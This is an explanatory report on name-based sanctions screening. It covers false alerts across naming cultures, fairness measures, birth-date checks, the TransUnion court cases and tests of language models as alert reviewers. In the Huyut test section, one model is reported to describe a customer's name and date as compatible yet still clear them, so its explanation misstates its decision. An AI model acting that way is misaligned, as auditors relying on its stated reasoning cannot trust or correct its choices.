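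The gap in false alerts is less certain than it looks. To make Chinese pairs the large majority, the researchers deleted 80% of the non-matching pairs that included someone in Germany, which also removed most of the chances for a false match there. If the deleted pairs would have caused errors at the same rate as the remaining ones, restoring them would raise Ditto's false alert share for Germany from 6% to about 24%, the same as for China. The naive Bayes share would rise from 42% to about 78%, still well below China's 97%. The figures for misses are less affected because the researchers deleted no true matches, though the deletions could have affected the matchers' training.

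Two measures revealed unfairness most often across the study. Positive predictive value parity means that the same share of each group's alerts is correct, and true positive rate parity means that the matcher finds the same share of each group's true matches. In this report's terms, the first compares false alert shares and the second compares misses.

Comparing false positive rates revealed less, partly because most pairs are not matches, so even many wrong links can produce a low rate. When 1,000 records are compared with another 1,000 that describe the same people, only 1,000 of the million pairs are true matches. A matcher that wrongly links 0.2% of one group's pairs and 0.02% of another's has a false positive rate ten times higher for the first group. But Shahbazi and colleagues subtracted one rate from the other and counted differences of up to 20 percentage points as fair, so this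 gap of 0.18 points would pass. Dividing the rates to get a disparity ratio would show the tenfold difference.

A low false-match rate per pair of names can still mean a high rate of false alerts per person, because each person is checked against many entries. At one false match in 10,000 pairs, a user checked against 7,000 entries would have about a 50% chance of at least one false alert, if the errors were independent. The chance would be higher for a user whose name resembles several entries.

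### The UK regulator's screening tests

Banks' own systems have had less scrutiny of this kind. *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms*, published by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority in May 2026, covers reviews of more than 150 firms since February 2022. It includes tests of how well the firms' software recognised names from the UK sanctions list. When names matched exactly, 90% of the alerts raised in testing correctly identified the listed party, compared with 75% when spellings were slightly altered.

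The FCA words these figures as shares of alerts, not detection rates. Taken literally, they mean that 10% and 25% of the alerts were false, but the test included many listed names. Among the firms that reported automated or repeat screening in 2024–25, 95% had found no true match among their clients since 2022, so practically all of their client alerts must have been false.

The FCA gives no results by nationality or language, but some of the faults it found would affect certain naming cultures more than others. Some systems skipped one-word names by default, and some cut off or failed on very long names without raising an alert. In others, a title or honorific left in the name field lowered the score below the threshold. Some could not reliably handle names with non-Latin characters.

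These faults mostly cause missed matches. A system that skips one-word names will neither catch a listed Indonesian with a single name nor flag an innocent one. A regulator would favor fixing the fault, but the fix would expose a new group of innocent people to false positives. A firm that makes the fix should expect complaints from people it has never flagged before, and should have a second identifier ready to clear those people.

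### One threshold, several thresholds or weights for rare names

The simplest policy is one threshold for everyone. Auditors can check it, and users can't get a more lenient test by choosing another spelling or script. But a neutral rule may still be discriminatory in law. Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, a service provider may not apply a rule that puts one ethnic group at a particular disadvantage unless the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Complying with sanctions is clearly a legitimate aim. It is harder for a company to argue that its threshold is proportionate if it has never measured its errors by group, or if it refuses people when it could ask for a birth date.

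A company could instead set a separate threshold for each group so that all groups have the same false positive rate. In the invented service with 10 million users, 8% of a community of one million are wrongly flagged, compared with about 0.2% of everyone else. Raising the community's threshold until its rate also fell to about 0.2% would spare nearly 78,000 people. Lowering the threshold for everyone else would also equalise the rates, but it would flag about 700,000 more innocent people and benefit nobody in the community.

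This remedy faces a stronger legal objection. The company would have to guess each user's ethnicity and then apply a stricter test to some people because of it. British law treats that as direct race discrimination, which a company generally cannot justify. Defenders could reply that thresholds can depend on the text of the name, such as its length, number of parts or original script. That is legally safer, though a court might still treat script as a stand-in for ethnicity. The original script is also hard to determine, because most sign-up forms collect only Latin letters, and a user named Lee could have Korean, Chinese or English ancestors.

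Raising the threshold for one community weakens security because it also lets more of that community's listed members through. *Threshold-Independent Fair Matching through Score Calibration* proposes adjusting each group's scores instead, so that groups are treated alike whatever threshold the company sets. The company then doesn't have to tune a separate threshold for each group, but the method still needs to know who belongs to which group. Neither approach can help when a stranger's name scores higher than a variant of the listed person's own name, as with Mohammed Hussein and Muhammad Hasan.

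Weighting names by rarity deals with the cause more directly. An ordinary similarity score treats a match on a common name the same as a match on a rare one. But if a share q of the population has a name, a match on it is roughly 1/q times as likely for the listed person as for a random stranger. A match on Kim in South Korea, where 21.5% of people have the name, multiplies the odds that two records describe the same person by about 4.7, while a match on Smith in the United States, where 0.8% have it, multiplies them by about 125.

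ComplyAdvantage already sells a matcher that works this way. An exact match on the name Muhammad Ali scores 34, rising to 67 if the country also matches and to 95 if the year of birth does too. A rare name, Concetta Fierravanti-Wells, scores 98 without either. OpenSanctions (2023) mentioned name frequencies as a possible future feature. Its logic-v2 matcher now gives less weight to generic business words such as "Holding", but its published settings include no equivalent for common personal names.

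The legal objection is that sanctions also apply to listed people with common names. With a threshold of 50, a listed Muhammad Ali would pass if he gave only his name, and anyone hoping to avoid detection would have a reason to adopt a common name. The company can address this by asking users with low scores for more information instead of clearing them, but this works only if the list entry contains other details to compare.

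The practical objection is that the frequency table may not match a service's users. A name that is rare in the United States may be common among users in Seoul or Karachi, so an American table would give those users scores that are too high and make the disparity worse. A company with millions of users could instead count names among its own customers, without guessing anyone's ethnicity. It would first have to combine the different spellings of each name, or it would treat each spelling of Mohammed as rarer than the name is.

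Rarity weighting shifts some false positives to people with unusual names, because an innocent person who shares a rare name with a listed person gets a very high score. This affects few people, since few share a rare name. ComplyAdvantage describes its scoring but gives no error rates by group, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Of the three remedies, though, only rarity weighting reduces false positives among people with common names without first sorting users into groups.

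## What a date of birth or other second identifier corrects

No name score can separate two people who have exactly the same name, so a second identifier is needed. Date of birth is the usual choice because nearly every adult can supply one without a document and many watchlist entries include one.

### The arithmetic of birth dates

If adults' birth dates were spread evenly over 60 years, or about 21,900 days, about one namesake in 21,900 would share the listed person's full date of birth and one in 60 would share the birth year. A check that also accepts the year before and the year after would match one namesake in 20.

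| What must agree besides the name | Chance that a namesake still matches | Left of 100,000 namesakes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Certain | 100,000 |
| Birth year, within ten years | About 1 in 3 | 35,000 |
| Birth year, within one year | 1 in 20 | 5,000 |
| Birth year | 1 in 60 | 1,667 |
| Day and month, any year | 1 in 365 | 274 |
| Month and year | 1 in 720 | 139 |
| Full date | 1 in 21,900 | 5 |

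The gap between the rows is why OpenAI's product lead asked Persona which parts of a date must match. But the birth year alone clears more than 98% of namesakes, and the day and month can only remove some of the remaining 1,667. A company that wants to collect minimal data could ask for only the year and lose very little accuracy.

Namesakes tend to be close in age, so real birth dates are not spread so evenly. If everyone with a listed man's name were born in the same 20-year period as him, one in 20 would share his birth year, three times the rate in the table.

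### Why real gains are smaller

Missing dates set a limit that no amount of customer data can lower. If a share m of the name matches involve list entries without a date, and a date check leaves a share d of the others, then:

share of false positives left = m + (1 − m) × d

If one match in five is against an entry with no date of birth, checking the birth year leaves 21.3% of the false positives and checking the full date leaves 20.0%, so asking users for the full date instead of only the year helps very little. The same is true when an entry has only a year, or "approximately 1981", because the company has no day or month to compare.

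Allowing for typing errors also weakens the check. If a listed person was born on 21 June 1971 and the system accepts any date with one wrong digit, 32 other dates between 1948 and 2007 also match, including 22 June 1971, 21 May 1971 and 21 June 1981. For an adult namesake born in that period, the chance of a match rises from one in 21,900 to about one in 660. This is still a good check, and without the tolerance a typing error could cause the system to miss a listed person.

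Default dates are harder to deal with. When nobody recorded a person's exact date of birth, officials often enter 1 January, as they have for many refugees. If 30% of a group have 1 January in their papers, and so does the listed person, a namesake in the group shares that person's full date of birth about once in 200 cases, roughly 110 times as often as if birth dates were spread evenly. If everyone in the group had 1 January, the full date would distinguish namesakes no better than the year alone.

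Software can add to the problem by storing a year-only entry as 1 January of that year. The check then fully matches innocent people recorded with that date, and may clear the listed person, who was probably born on another day. A sensible system treats 1 January as "year known, day unknown", both on the list and in the customer's record. The year itself may be an official's guess, so the check should also allow for some error in it.

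A conflicting date of birth must also lower the match score enough to outweigh the matching name. In OpenSanctions' logic-v2 matcher, when the records give only birth years, a user whose name exactly matches a listed person's but whose birth year differs still scores 0.85, above the default threshold of 0.7.

Birth dates do not necessarily make errors more equal, either. In the invented service with 10 million sign-ups, the disparity ratio between the heavily flagged community and everyone else is 36. A birth-year check that works equally well for both groups cuts the community's false positives from 80,000 to about 1,333 and everyone else's from 19,950 to about 333, so the ratio stays the same. If a tenth of the community's false positives come from entries without a date, while all the entries that affect other users have one, the community's total still falls by 88%, to 9,200. But the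 disparity ratio rises to about 250, and most of the people still wrongly flagged belong to that community.

### Sandra Cortez and the 27-year gap

Two American court cases show what happens when a company ignores birth dates it already has. Both concern TransUnion, one of the three largest US credit bureaus, which sold lenders an add-on to its credit reports that warned of possible matches with OFAC's main sanctions list. TransUnion matched on names alone. The vendor of OpenAI's screening service says the service also compares birth dates and countries, so its errors should be rarer than TransUnion's.

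Sandra Cortez, born in Chicago in 1944, went to buy a car in Colorado in March 2005 with a credit score of about 760. The dealer's copy of her credit report had alerts for Sandra Cortes Quintero, a listed Colombian born in 1971. In the appeals court's opinion, *Sandra Cortez v. Trans Union, LLC*, Chief Judge McKee (2010) explains that TransUnion had sent only Cortez's name to its list supplier, Accuity. TransUnion did this even when it had more information about a person, and it reported a match whenever two names were similar.

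TransUnion matched on names alone because a name was "the only common denominator" in all the list's entries, according to testimony that McKee quotes. Some entries had no birth date, address or Social Security number. That justifies a name-only alert when an entry has no birth date, but the entry for Cortes Quintero had one. A report the dealer pulled in June 2005, reprinted in *TransUnion LLC v. Sergio L. Ramirez, Joint Appendix* (2021), gives Cortez's birth date as 5/44 and, in the alerts, the listed woman's as 06/21/1971.

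The dealership's finance manager had never seen such an alert. He looked up the list, asked Cortez whether she had ever lived abroad, and told her he would have to check with the FBI. She wrote that she had spent six and a half hours there. A jury awarded her $50,000 in compensation and $750,000 in punitive damages. The trial judge reduced the punitive damages to $100,000, and the appeals court upheld the reduced award in 2010. According to a later complaint against TransUnion, *Al Shaikli v. Trans Union LLC*, the appeals court called the company's failure to use available birth dates reprehensible.

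By the time of the trial, TransUnion had blocked alerts for anyone named Sandra Cortez. This spared her namesakes, but it would also have cleared the woman on the list if she had applied for credit under that spelling. Comparing birth dates would have cleared Cortez, who was born in 1944, and still flagged the listed woman, who was born in 1971.

### Sergio Ramirez and the Supreme Court

In October 2010, OFAC's director, Adam Szubin, wrote to TransUnion that screening products without "rudimentary checks" could harm innocent customers. TransUnion replied on 7 February 2011 that it already did more than rudimentary checks. For example, it required at least two parts of a name to match and ignored one-word aliases. It was waiting for a software update that would let it compare birth dates.

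The reply also reports that fewer than 0.5% of searches produced a possible match, a rare figure from a working system. Hardly any applicants for credit are under sanctions, so this is close to a false positive rate for matching on names alone. A million searches could therefore produce almost 5,000 false alerts.

Twenty days after that letter, Sergio L. Ramirez tried to buy a car in Dublin, California. TransUnion's report matched Ramirez, who was born in 1976, to Sergio Humberto Ramirez Aguirre, born in 1951, and Sergio Alberto Ramirez Rivera, born in 1964. The salesman told him he was on "a terrorist list" and refused to look into it further, according to the appeals court's opinion, which TransUnion (2020) attached to its petition to the Supreme Court. His wife bought the car in her name alone.

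Other checks did not flag the same man. The *Joint Appendix* contains a separate OFAC check from the dealership, dated the same day, with the result "No match found". A 2011 report from Experian, another large credit bureau, did not flag him either. Neither document gives the matching rule, so birth dates or a stricter comparison of names could explain the difference.

Ramirez sued on behalf of everyone who had asked TransUnion for their own file in the first seven months of 2011 and received a letter about a possible match. At the time, the product compared only first and last names, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion gave third parties reports containing the alerts for 1,853 of the 8,185 class members during that period, but not for the other 6,332.

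The court held, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 had standing to sue in federal court over the inaccurate alerts. The majority compared the harm to defamation, in which a false statement damages a reputation only once someone else learns of it. The other 6,332 faced only a risk that a lender would one day see the alert, and the majority held that this risk alone could not support a claim for damages, as JD Supra's *Supreme Court Addresses Concrete Harm, Limits Standing in FCRA Class Action* explains. Only Ramirez had standing to complain about the format of TransUnion's letters, because there was no evidence that anyone else had opened one.

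Neither number includes everyone affected. The class left out people who never asked for their file, and the 1,853 covers only seven months. In a brief supporting Ramirez, *TransUnion LLC v. Sergio L. Ramirez* (2021), the UC Berkeley Center for Consumer Law and Economic Justice argued that TransUnion had probably sent out every class member's report at least twice between February 2010 and December 2013.

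TransUnion's staff worked on a birth-date rule in 2011. They first advised against one because they found no version that would remove only false positives. After a meeting with the legal department in July, they drafted a rule that dropped an alert if the two birth years differed by more than ten. By the arithmetic above, a rule that loose still flags about a third of namesakes. But it would have cleared both Cortez, who was 27 years older than the woman on the list, and Ramirez, who was 25 years younger than one of the men he matched and 12 years younger than the other.

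### The names of the class members

The lawyers in Ramirez's case agreed to put a list of the class members' names and addresses into evidence but to keep it out of the jury room. Their agreement does not group the members by ethnicity, so the evidence of their ethnicity is indirect.

The UC Berkeley Center for Consumer Law and Economic Justice argued in a brief that Hispanic people would make up a larger share of those flagged than of the population. It based this on the US sanctions list and census data, not on a count of the class. According to the brief, Hispanic surnames dominated the list, and nearly a quarter of the people on it came from Mexico, Venezuela or Colombia. Hispanic Americans are also more likely than white Americans to share a surname with one another. The brief predates the large wave of Russian listings, so it describes the list of Ramirez's time better than today's.

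TransUnion's own papers also suggest that Hispanic people were overrepresented in the class. When it launched the product in 2002, it gave customers a file of 15 sample applicants for testing, presumably chosen to set off alerts. Twelve had Spanish or Portuguese surnames, two had Arabic names, and the last was named Joseph Gilbert. Californians made up 18.5% of the class (1,518 of the 8,192 people in an early count), while the state had about 12% of the US population. An excess of Hispanic members could explain this, but so could Californians asking for their credit files more often.

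However, TransUnion argued that Ramirez's Spanish surname made him atypical of the class, which would make little sense if nearly everyone in it had one. The judge was not persuaded that it mattered. Hispanic people were probably over-represented, but this evidence is not enough to calculate a disparity ratio. Someone with the class list could make a reasonable estimate by comparing its surnames with the census.

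### What Secure Flight changed

US airlines used to check passengers against the government's lists themselves. *Correcting False Positives* (Rosenzweig and Jonas, 2005) described that system as a loose comparison of names, because the name was often the only detail that the watchlist and the airline's reservation shared. In the paper's example, a passenger named Mohammed Al-Saiyad has given the airline his address and telephone number, but they don't help him because the watchlist has no address or telephone number to compare them with.

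The Secure Flight program moved the matching from the airlines to the TSA by the end of 2010. Passengers must now give their full name, date of birth and gender when they book. A full name can separate people who share only a first name and surname, as it could have separated Sergio L. Ramirez from Sergio Humberto Ramirez Aguirre. Gender helps much less. It clears a woman named Kim Min Jun if the listed person is a man, but it rarely separates people named Mohammed Hassan, since nearly all of them are male.

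The birth date should have cleared far more passengers than either, but no sound official baseline exists for measuring the change, because the airlines had no ready count of the passengers they cleared themselves. A drop in cases reaching the government's screening office would not show how many people the old name check had flagged.

The watchlist also grew, from 150,000 records in 2004 to about 1.8 million in November 2022, according to a 2023 report by the majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. If twelve times as many records produced twelve times as many name matches, and a birth-date check cleared 19 in 20 of them, the number of uncleared matches would fall by only 40%. This is only an illustration, since airline screening uses parts of the watchlist and many records may be alternative spellings, but it shows how a much better check can produce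 a modest fall in complaints.

It is also unknown whether some naming cultures benefited more than others. The committee's staff found that neither the TSA nor the border agency collects data that would show whether particular groups face repeated screening.

### Asking everyone or only those flagged

An AI service can reduce false positives by collecting more personal data, but that data can be stolen. Ten million passport scans are an attractive target for thieves, and nearly all the scans would belong to people whose names match nothing. Some people have no passport or other document that the service accepts, so requiring one from everyone excludes them whatever their name is.

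The alternative is to ask only the people the name check flags. The table compares these two policies for the invented service with 10 million sign-ups, along with a third in which everyone types a birth year and only those who still match a list entry must show a document. It assumes that 5% of the heavily flagged community and 1% of other users have no acceptable document, and that every list entry has a birth year.

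| | Everyone shows a document | People flagged by name | People flagged by name and birth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| People asked for a document | 10 million | 100,000 | About 1,700 |
| Shut out, community of one million | 50,000 | 4,000 | 67 |
| Shut out, all other users | 90,000 | 200 | 3 |

Asking only flagged people for a document would shut out 4,000 members of the community, while asking everyone would shut out 50,000. The narrower policy can still look unfair. About 8% of the community would have to produce a document, compared with 0.2% of other users, and the community would account for 95% of those shut out, compared with 36% if everyone were asked. People in the community might reasonably resent the extra demands on them and still prefer this policy to asking everyone.

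The better argument for asking everyone for a birth year is security. A listed person can enter a false year, and asking only after a name match gives them a strong hint that doing so would help. Asking everyone at sign-up avoids giving that hint, though it does not stop someone who already knows how the check works. Requiring documents would catch many more lies. In the example, though, there are at most 50 listed people, and requiring documents from everyone shuts out 140,000 innocent people, or 2,800 for each listed person. That is hard to defend for an ordinary chatbot, but easier for a model that could do serious damage if misused, which would also have far fewer applicants.

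OpenAI's arrangement, which keeps document checks as a fallback, is closest to the third policy. Persona points out that even a 1% match rate among OpenAI's millions of users would subject many people to a harder sign-up or a manual review. Checking birth dates does a lot to keep that number down, but OpenAI has not published how many people this clears.

The table's figure of 1,700 would be much higher for a real list. If one name match in five involved an entry with no date of birth, about 21,000 people would still have to show a document, and for many of them it would prove nothing. Apple had Sean Byrne's passport and refused him anyway. A company should therefore check what an entry contains before asking for a document, and request only details it can compare with the entry.

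## How banks clear alerts, and what language models change

Bank staff, usually at two levels, compare customers' details with list entries. In the procedure Huyut describes, the screening software raises an alert and a level-1 analyst tries to clear it. The analyst checks whether the customer's date of birth conflicts with every date on the entry, and whether the customer's name is a different name or another spelling of the listed one. If neither check clears the customer, the alert goes to a level-2 investigator.

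The rules favour escalation. Under the written policy in Huyut's test, an analyst could close an alert only with clear evidence that the customer was not the listed person. A date of birth with the day and month swapped did not count as a conflict, and a different nationality was not enough on its own. So if the list entry had no date of birth, a customer with exactly the same name would always go to level 2.

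US banks have a similar procedure. OFAC advises them that a match on only one part of a name, such as the surname, is not valid. OFAC's *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?* recommends that firms do their own analysis first, and invites them to contact OFAC if the name is reasonably close and the customer is in the same area as the listed person. Sinnar (2007), in *The OFAC List*, wrote that when an entry gave just a name, firms could clear a customer only by calling the Treasury. OFAC later announced that it would close its telephone hotline at the end of 2024 and take questions online, according to America's Credit Unions' *We have a hit on the OFAC List. Now what?*.

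Analysts also know that wrongly clearing a listed person can bring the bank a fine, while wrongly escalating an innocent customer mostly wastes the customer's time. Mondaq's *New OFSI Decision Gives Best Guidance Yet on Sanctions Due Diligence* describes a fine the UK's sanctions office imposed on a bank that had dealt with a listed person. The bank discovered the problem only when a variant of the person's name matched a separate list of politicians and officials. Its lack of clear rules for escalating possible matches counted against it.

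Once a bank has cleared someone, it can add them to a "false hit list", which stops its software from raising the same alert again. OFAC issued guidance on these lists in October 2015, according to Winston & Strawn's *Guidance on False Hit Lists as a Compliance Tool* (2015). The clearance helps the customer only at that bank. The bank also has to recheck it when the sanctions entry changes, or the list could suppress a real match.

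### What happens to the customer meanwhile

The effect of an alert depends on whether the transaction can wait. A bank can hold an ordinary transfer while an analyst reviews the alert, and most customers will never know. A euro instant payment must arrive within ten seconds, too little time for a human review, so banks reject flagged payments or send them as ordinary transfers.

Banks used to screen every cross-border instant payment within the EU separately. The sender's bank and the recipient's bank each checked both names, so either bank could stop a payment by wrongly flagging either name. Someone whose name was often flagged could have the same trouble with each new payment.

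EU rules now require banks to check their customers against the EU lists at least once a day, according to SAS's *Sanction screening changes due to the Instant Payment Regulation* (2025). If a customer's name matches, the bank suspends instant payments for that person until it has clearly established that the match is false. This should be better for most namesakes, since one review can replace a series of rejected payments. But a customer whose case is hard to resolve loses all instant payments until the review ends.

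The European Commission expected the change to eliminate wrongful rejections. But Finextra's *Banks expect to lose millions in interest due to Sepa Instant* describes a survey in which more than half of banks reported a surge in payments rejected because of sanctions screening. This may be because many banks also screen against national or US lists.

### How many bank alerts are false

Payment providers told the European Commission that as many as 99.8% of the payments they flagged were false positives. This is the best-sourced figure, and it comes from the Commission's impact assessment for the instant payment rules, published by the Council of the EU. Eleven providers also reported rejecting between 0.4% and 9.4% of their cross-border instant payments after screening in the previous 12 months, with an average of 3.5%. At about 15 million such payments a year, 3.5% would be 525,000 rejected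 payments, nearly all of them legitimate.

The European Commission's *Instant payments factsheet* (2022) overstates the problem by presenting the highest of the 11 answers, 9.4%, as the general rejection rate. The providers also reported the figures themselves, and the figures count payments instead of customers, so one person with a frequently flagged name could account for dozens of rejections.

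American data also suggest that true matches are extremely rare. The Bank Policy Institute, a US banking trade group, surveyed its industry about 2017 in *Getting to Effectiveness*. The median rate of true matches was 0.00004%, or one in 2.5 million, and some institutions had found none among their customers. This rate is probably a share of everything screened, not of alerts, so it can't be used to calculate how many alerts were false. The institutions had more than 915 people working on US sanctions compliance and spent about $173 million on it.

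The more familiar figures of 90% to 99% are much harder to trace, and some don't concern names. Furst's *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems* attributes 90% to 95% to the consulting firm PwC. The screening vendor's article *SEPA Instant Payments and the End of Batch Screening* attributes "up to 90%" to McKinsey. Both figures are about transaction monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns of payments. Blueverge's *The 95 Percent Problem* gives 90% to 99% but credits only unnamed commentary, reviews and vendor analyses, so readers can't trace the figure to any data.

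More than 99.6% of sanctions alerts are false, according to an FF News article about an industry survey. The article also gives alert rates of 5% to 15%, far above the rate of under 0.5% that TransUnion reported in 2011. The share of alerts that are false in bank name screening is therefore probably above 99%, but that estimate depends largely on what banks and their suppliers say about themselves.

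### Which customers are delayed or refused

These totals do not show whose names set off the alerts. Sinnar, writing for the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights of the San Francisco Bay Area, collected cases of customers whom businesses had confused with people on the US sanctions list. Six of these cases show that a match on a small part of a name could be enough to cause the confusion.

| Customer | Transaction | What matched | What happened |
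|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Kubbany, California | Mortgage | His middle name, Hassan, an alias of Saddam Hussein's son | The broker stopped returning his calls |
| A man in Phoenix | House purchase | First and last name, with no other details on the entry | The title company would not complete the sale until lawyers intervened |
| Saad Ali Muhammad, Chicago | Used car | Muhammad, a middle name of listed people | The alert stayed on his credit report despite his complaints |
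| A man near Sacramento | Collecting a $50 transfer | First and middle name, Mohammed Ali | He made fruitless enquiries for three days, then had to supply ID |
| The treasurer of Muslim Advocates | Receiving donations through PayPal | M. Yusuf Mohamed, a full name not on the list | PayPal blocked the account until he sent documents |
| A man in Roseville, California | Treadmill on credit | First name, Hussein | The bank imposed a 72-hour wait |

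The matches for Kubbany, Muhammad and the man in Roseville each involved only one part of a name, which OFAC's steps do not accept as a valid match. Kubbany was also born in Michigan and was 30 years older than the listed man. A trained analyst could have cleared all three in minutes. The match for the man in Phoenix was harder to clear, because his first and last names both matched and the entry had no birth date to compare.

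Five of the six cases involve Muslim names and one a Latino name. This fits the make-up of the list at the time, but these customers are also more likely to contact a civil rights group that works with immigrants. Nobody can calculate a rate from such cases. An OFAC official told the Lawyers' Committee in 2006 that the agency did not separately track complaints from misidentified people. A court later ordered the release of emails and other documents about such complaints, according to The New York Sun's *Consumers Are Caught In Terror List Tangle*. The health insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan checked patients, staff and doctors and counted 6,000 false positives and no real matches, but Sinnar does not break down the false positives by ethnicity.

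Sinnar also argues that bias can enter after the software flags a name. A salesperson might assume that a white customer's match is a mistake but treat an Arab customer's match as suspicious. A landlord could turn an applicant away by claiming that the flat was already taken, and the applicant would never learn about the alert. Sinnar cites an experiment in which temporary employment agencies in California responded least often to applicants with Arab or South Asian names, although all the applicants were equally qualified. The experiment tested hiring rather than sanctions checks, but it makes the concern plausible. Even if two groups were flagged at the same rate, staff could clear one group's alerts more often than the other's.

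The Treasury replied that mistakes can happen but that the list was worth keeping. Its spokeswoman, quoted in Fox News' *Debate Revived Over Private Use Of Terror Watch Lists*, cited success in cutting off money for terrorism. This is a reasonable defence of the list, but it does not justify making a man wait three days for $50 because his first two names were Mohammed Ali.

### The Federal Reserve staff test

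Many firms now use software for part of the review as well as for the first match. In *First Look*, a survey for 2026 by the vendor Alessa, 41% of respondents used AI or machine learning in screening, and another 39% planned to within a year. Both figures cover older techniques as well as language models.

Allen and Hatfield also gave language models the organisation names and addresses from the US sanctions lists that fuzzy matching had struggled to tell apart. They paired each of the 689 originals with an identical copy, an unrelated name or address, a variant and a lookalike, which made 2,756 comparisons. For "Havin Bank Limited", the variant was "Havin Bank Ltd" and the lookalike was "Haven Banking Co." The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help write the variants and lookalikes, which they reviewed in small batches.

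They used eight other models, a larger and a smaller one each from Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama, Mistral and Amazon's Nova families. Each model read a few worked examples and then scored every pair from 0 to 100. The researchers compared the results with those of ordinary fuzzy matching at thresholds from 80 to 95.

The strongest competing method was a weighted combination of fuzzy methods, applied after the researchers had standardised abbreviations such as "ltd". Compared with this method, the larger models produced 92% fewer false positives and the smaller models produced 80% fewer. Both groups of models found 11% more true matches.

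The models' gain in true matches over the average of four fuzzy methods was 40% on the original text, but only about 17% once the researchers had standardised the abbreviations. A short list of replacements could therefore achieve much of that gain. Standardising the text did little to reduce the models' advantage in false positives.

The models' scores clustered near 0 and 100, so moving the threshold hardly changed the results. That would make the choice between a threshold of 80 and one of 95 much less arbitrary. But if a model gives an innocent person a score of 98, they will still be flagged at any sensible threshold.

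The main drawback was that the language models were slow. The larger models took an average of three minutes for 400 comparisons, while fuzzy matching took about seven milliseconds. At 0.45 seconds per comparison, checking one new customer against the roughly 50,000 names on the main US list would take one of these models more than six hours.

Allen and Hatfield therefore propose a cascade, in which the model sees only the uncertain cases:

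1. If the two strings are identical, the system gives them a score of 100.
2. Otherwise it calculates the weighted fuzzy score. A score below 45 becomes 0, and a score above 98 becomes 100.
3. Only pairs in between go to a language model.

The cascade cut the larger models' average time for the 400 comparisons by 45%, to 99 seconds, with no loss of accuracy. With only the fastest of those models, the time fell to 49 seconds. The researchers chose the cut-offs of 45 and 98 after looking at how fuzzy scores related to the correct answers, so the cascade may do somewhat worse on new data. They expect banks to need the cascade for payments, but think slower processes such as account opening could use language models more freely. A sign-up check at an AI company is closer to account opening, though OpenAI's current check takes only about 18 milliseconds.

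The cascade would need changes before it could help most namesakes. Its first step treats identical strings as a match without using the model. That worked in the test because identical organisation names always referred to the same organisation, but two men named Mohammed Hassan can be different people.

The test also included no personal names. All its organisations and addresses came from ten Western countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, New Zealand, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers chose countries whose languages and alphabets they felt able to check. They acknowledge that the most common original languages on the US lists are Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi. The 92% reduction is good evidence about company names in Western Europe and the English-speaking world, but not about personal names such as Hassan or Kim.

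### The test with Turkish spellings

Huyut's test of November 2026 did use personal names, for 12,200 synthetic customers of a Turkish bank. Huyut pre-registered the test, fixing the hypotheses and statistical tests before running the models on the study data. Fuzzy matching found 93% of the listed people overall, but the rate varied with how their names were written. Each row below covers 200 people.

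| Form of the listed person's name | Found by fuzzy matching | Found with embeddings added |
|---|---|---|
| Exact name | 100% | 100% |
| Alias on the list | 100% | 100% |
| Changed word order or a missing part | 100% | 100% |
| One or two typing errors | 99% | 99.5% |
| Turkish version of a Cyrillic name | 90.5% | 96% |
| Turkish spelling of an Arabic-origin name | 69% | 74% |

Embeddings turn each name into a series of numbers, so a program can find similar names even in different scripts. Embeddings helped more with Cyrillic names, whose entries often included the original spelling. Even with them, the system missed about a quarter of listed people whose Arabic names had Turkish spellings, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman.

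This weakness probably protects some innocent people, because a system that fails to match a listed "Abd al-Rahman" with "Abdurrahman" will also fail to flag many innocent men who spell the name that way. Better matching removes that protection. In Huyut's test, adding embeddings found 22 more listed people but also flagged about 500 more innocent customers. A bank that improves its matching of Turkish spellings therefore also needs a better review stage.

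For that stage, Huyut gave the written policy and the full details of each alert to three open-weight models, which a bank can run on its own computers. Huyut mainly compared them with a simple rule that cleared a customer only if the date of birth conflicted with the entry. The table covers alerts from fuzzy matching alone. The last two columns show what share of the listed people with an alert each method wrongly cleared, first in the planned analysis and then without 21 faulty cases.

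| Reviewer | Innocent customers sent to level 2, per 1,000 screened | Misses, planned analysis | Misses, faulty cases removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date rule | 24.4 | 1.8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16.9 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 7.0 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.6 | 1.5% | 1.6% |

Gemma sent 7 of the 1,653 flagged innocent customers to level 2, while the date rule sent 298. The models did better because they could distinguish similar-looking surnames. Some customers in the test had the same birth date as a listed person but a different, similar-looking surname, so the date rule could not clear them.

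Such customers would be very rare in a real bank, since only about one adult in 21,900 has a given full date of birth. When the list entry has a full date, the simple rule would already clear almost everyone a model could clear. A model's judgment of names should be most useful when the entry has no date, but Huyut left those entries out of the test. The savings at a real bank could therefore be much smaller or larger than the table suggests.

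The faulty cases overturned the main safety result. Huyut had given half of the listed people small date errors that reviewers were supposed to ignore under the policy. In one type of error, the program changed a digit of the day. If this produced a day of 0 or above 28, the program replaced it with 18. For someone born on the 30th, the 18th is a real conflict under the policy, so the date rule was right to clear the customer, but the test counted this as a miss. The models mostly escalated these customers, which violated the policy, and the test counted that as a success.

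Huyut decided in advance that a model was safe enough if its miss rate was at most two percentage points above the rule's, after allowing for chance. All three models passed. Huyut then traced the rule's misses to the 21 cases and repeated the analysis without them. The rule now missed nobody, and the models' miss rates could plausibly be as much as 2.5 to 3.2 points higher. No model met the standard this time, so the test doesn't show that a bank could safely replace the date rule with a model.

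The models also failed in different ways. DeepSeek mostly treated small date errors as conflicts, while Gemma often mistook typos and changes in word order for different names. Qwen often correctly described the name and date as compatible but still cleared the person, so an auditor who read only its explanation might have missed the wrong decision.

Huyut suggests having a rule compare the dates and a model judge only the names, but did not test this combination. Huyut also recommends that people check a sample of the alerts that models clear, partly because the EU will require human intervention in such decisions. These checks would catch listed people whose alerts were wrongly cleared. To find innocent people whom a model keeps escalating, a bank would also have to sample the escalated cases and compare them by type of name.

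### Real records from sanctions lists

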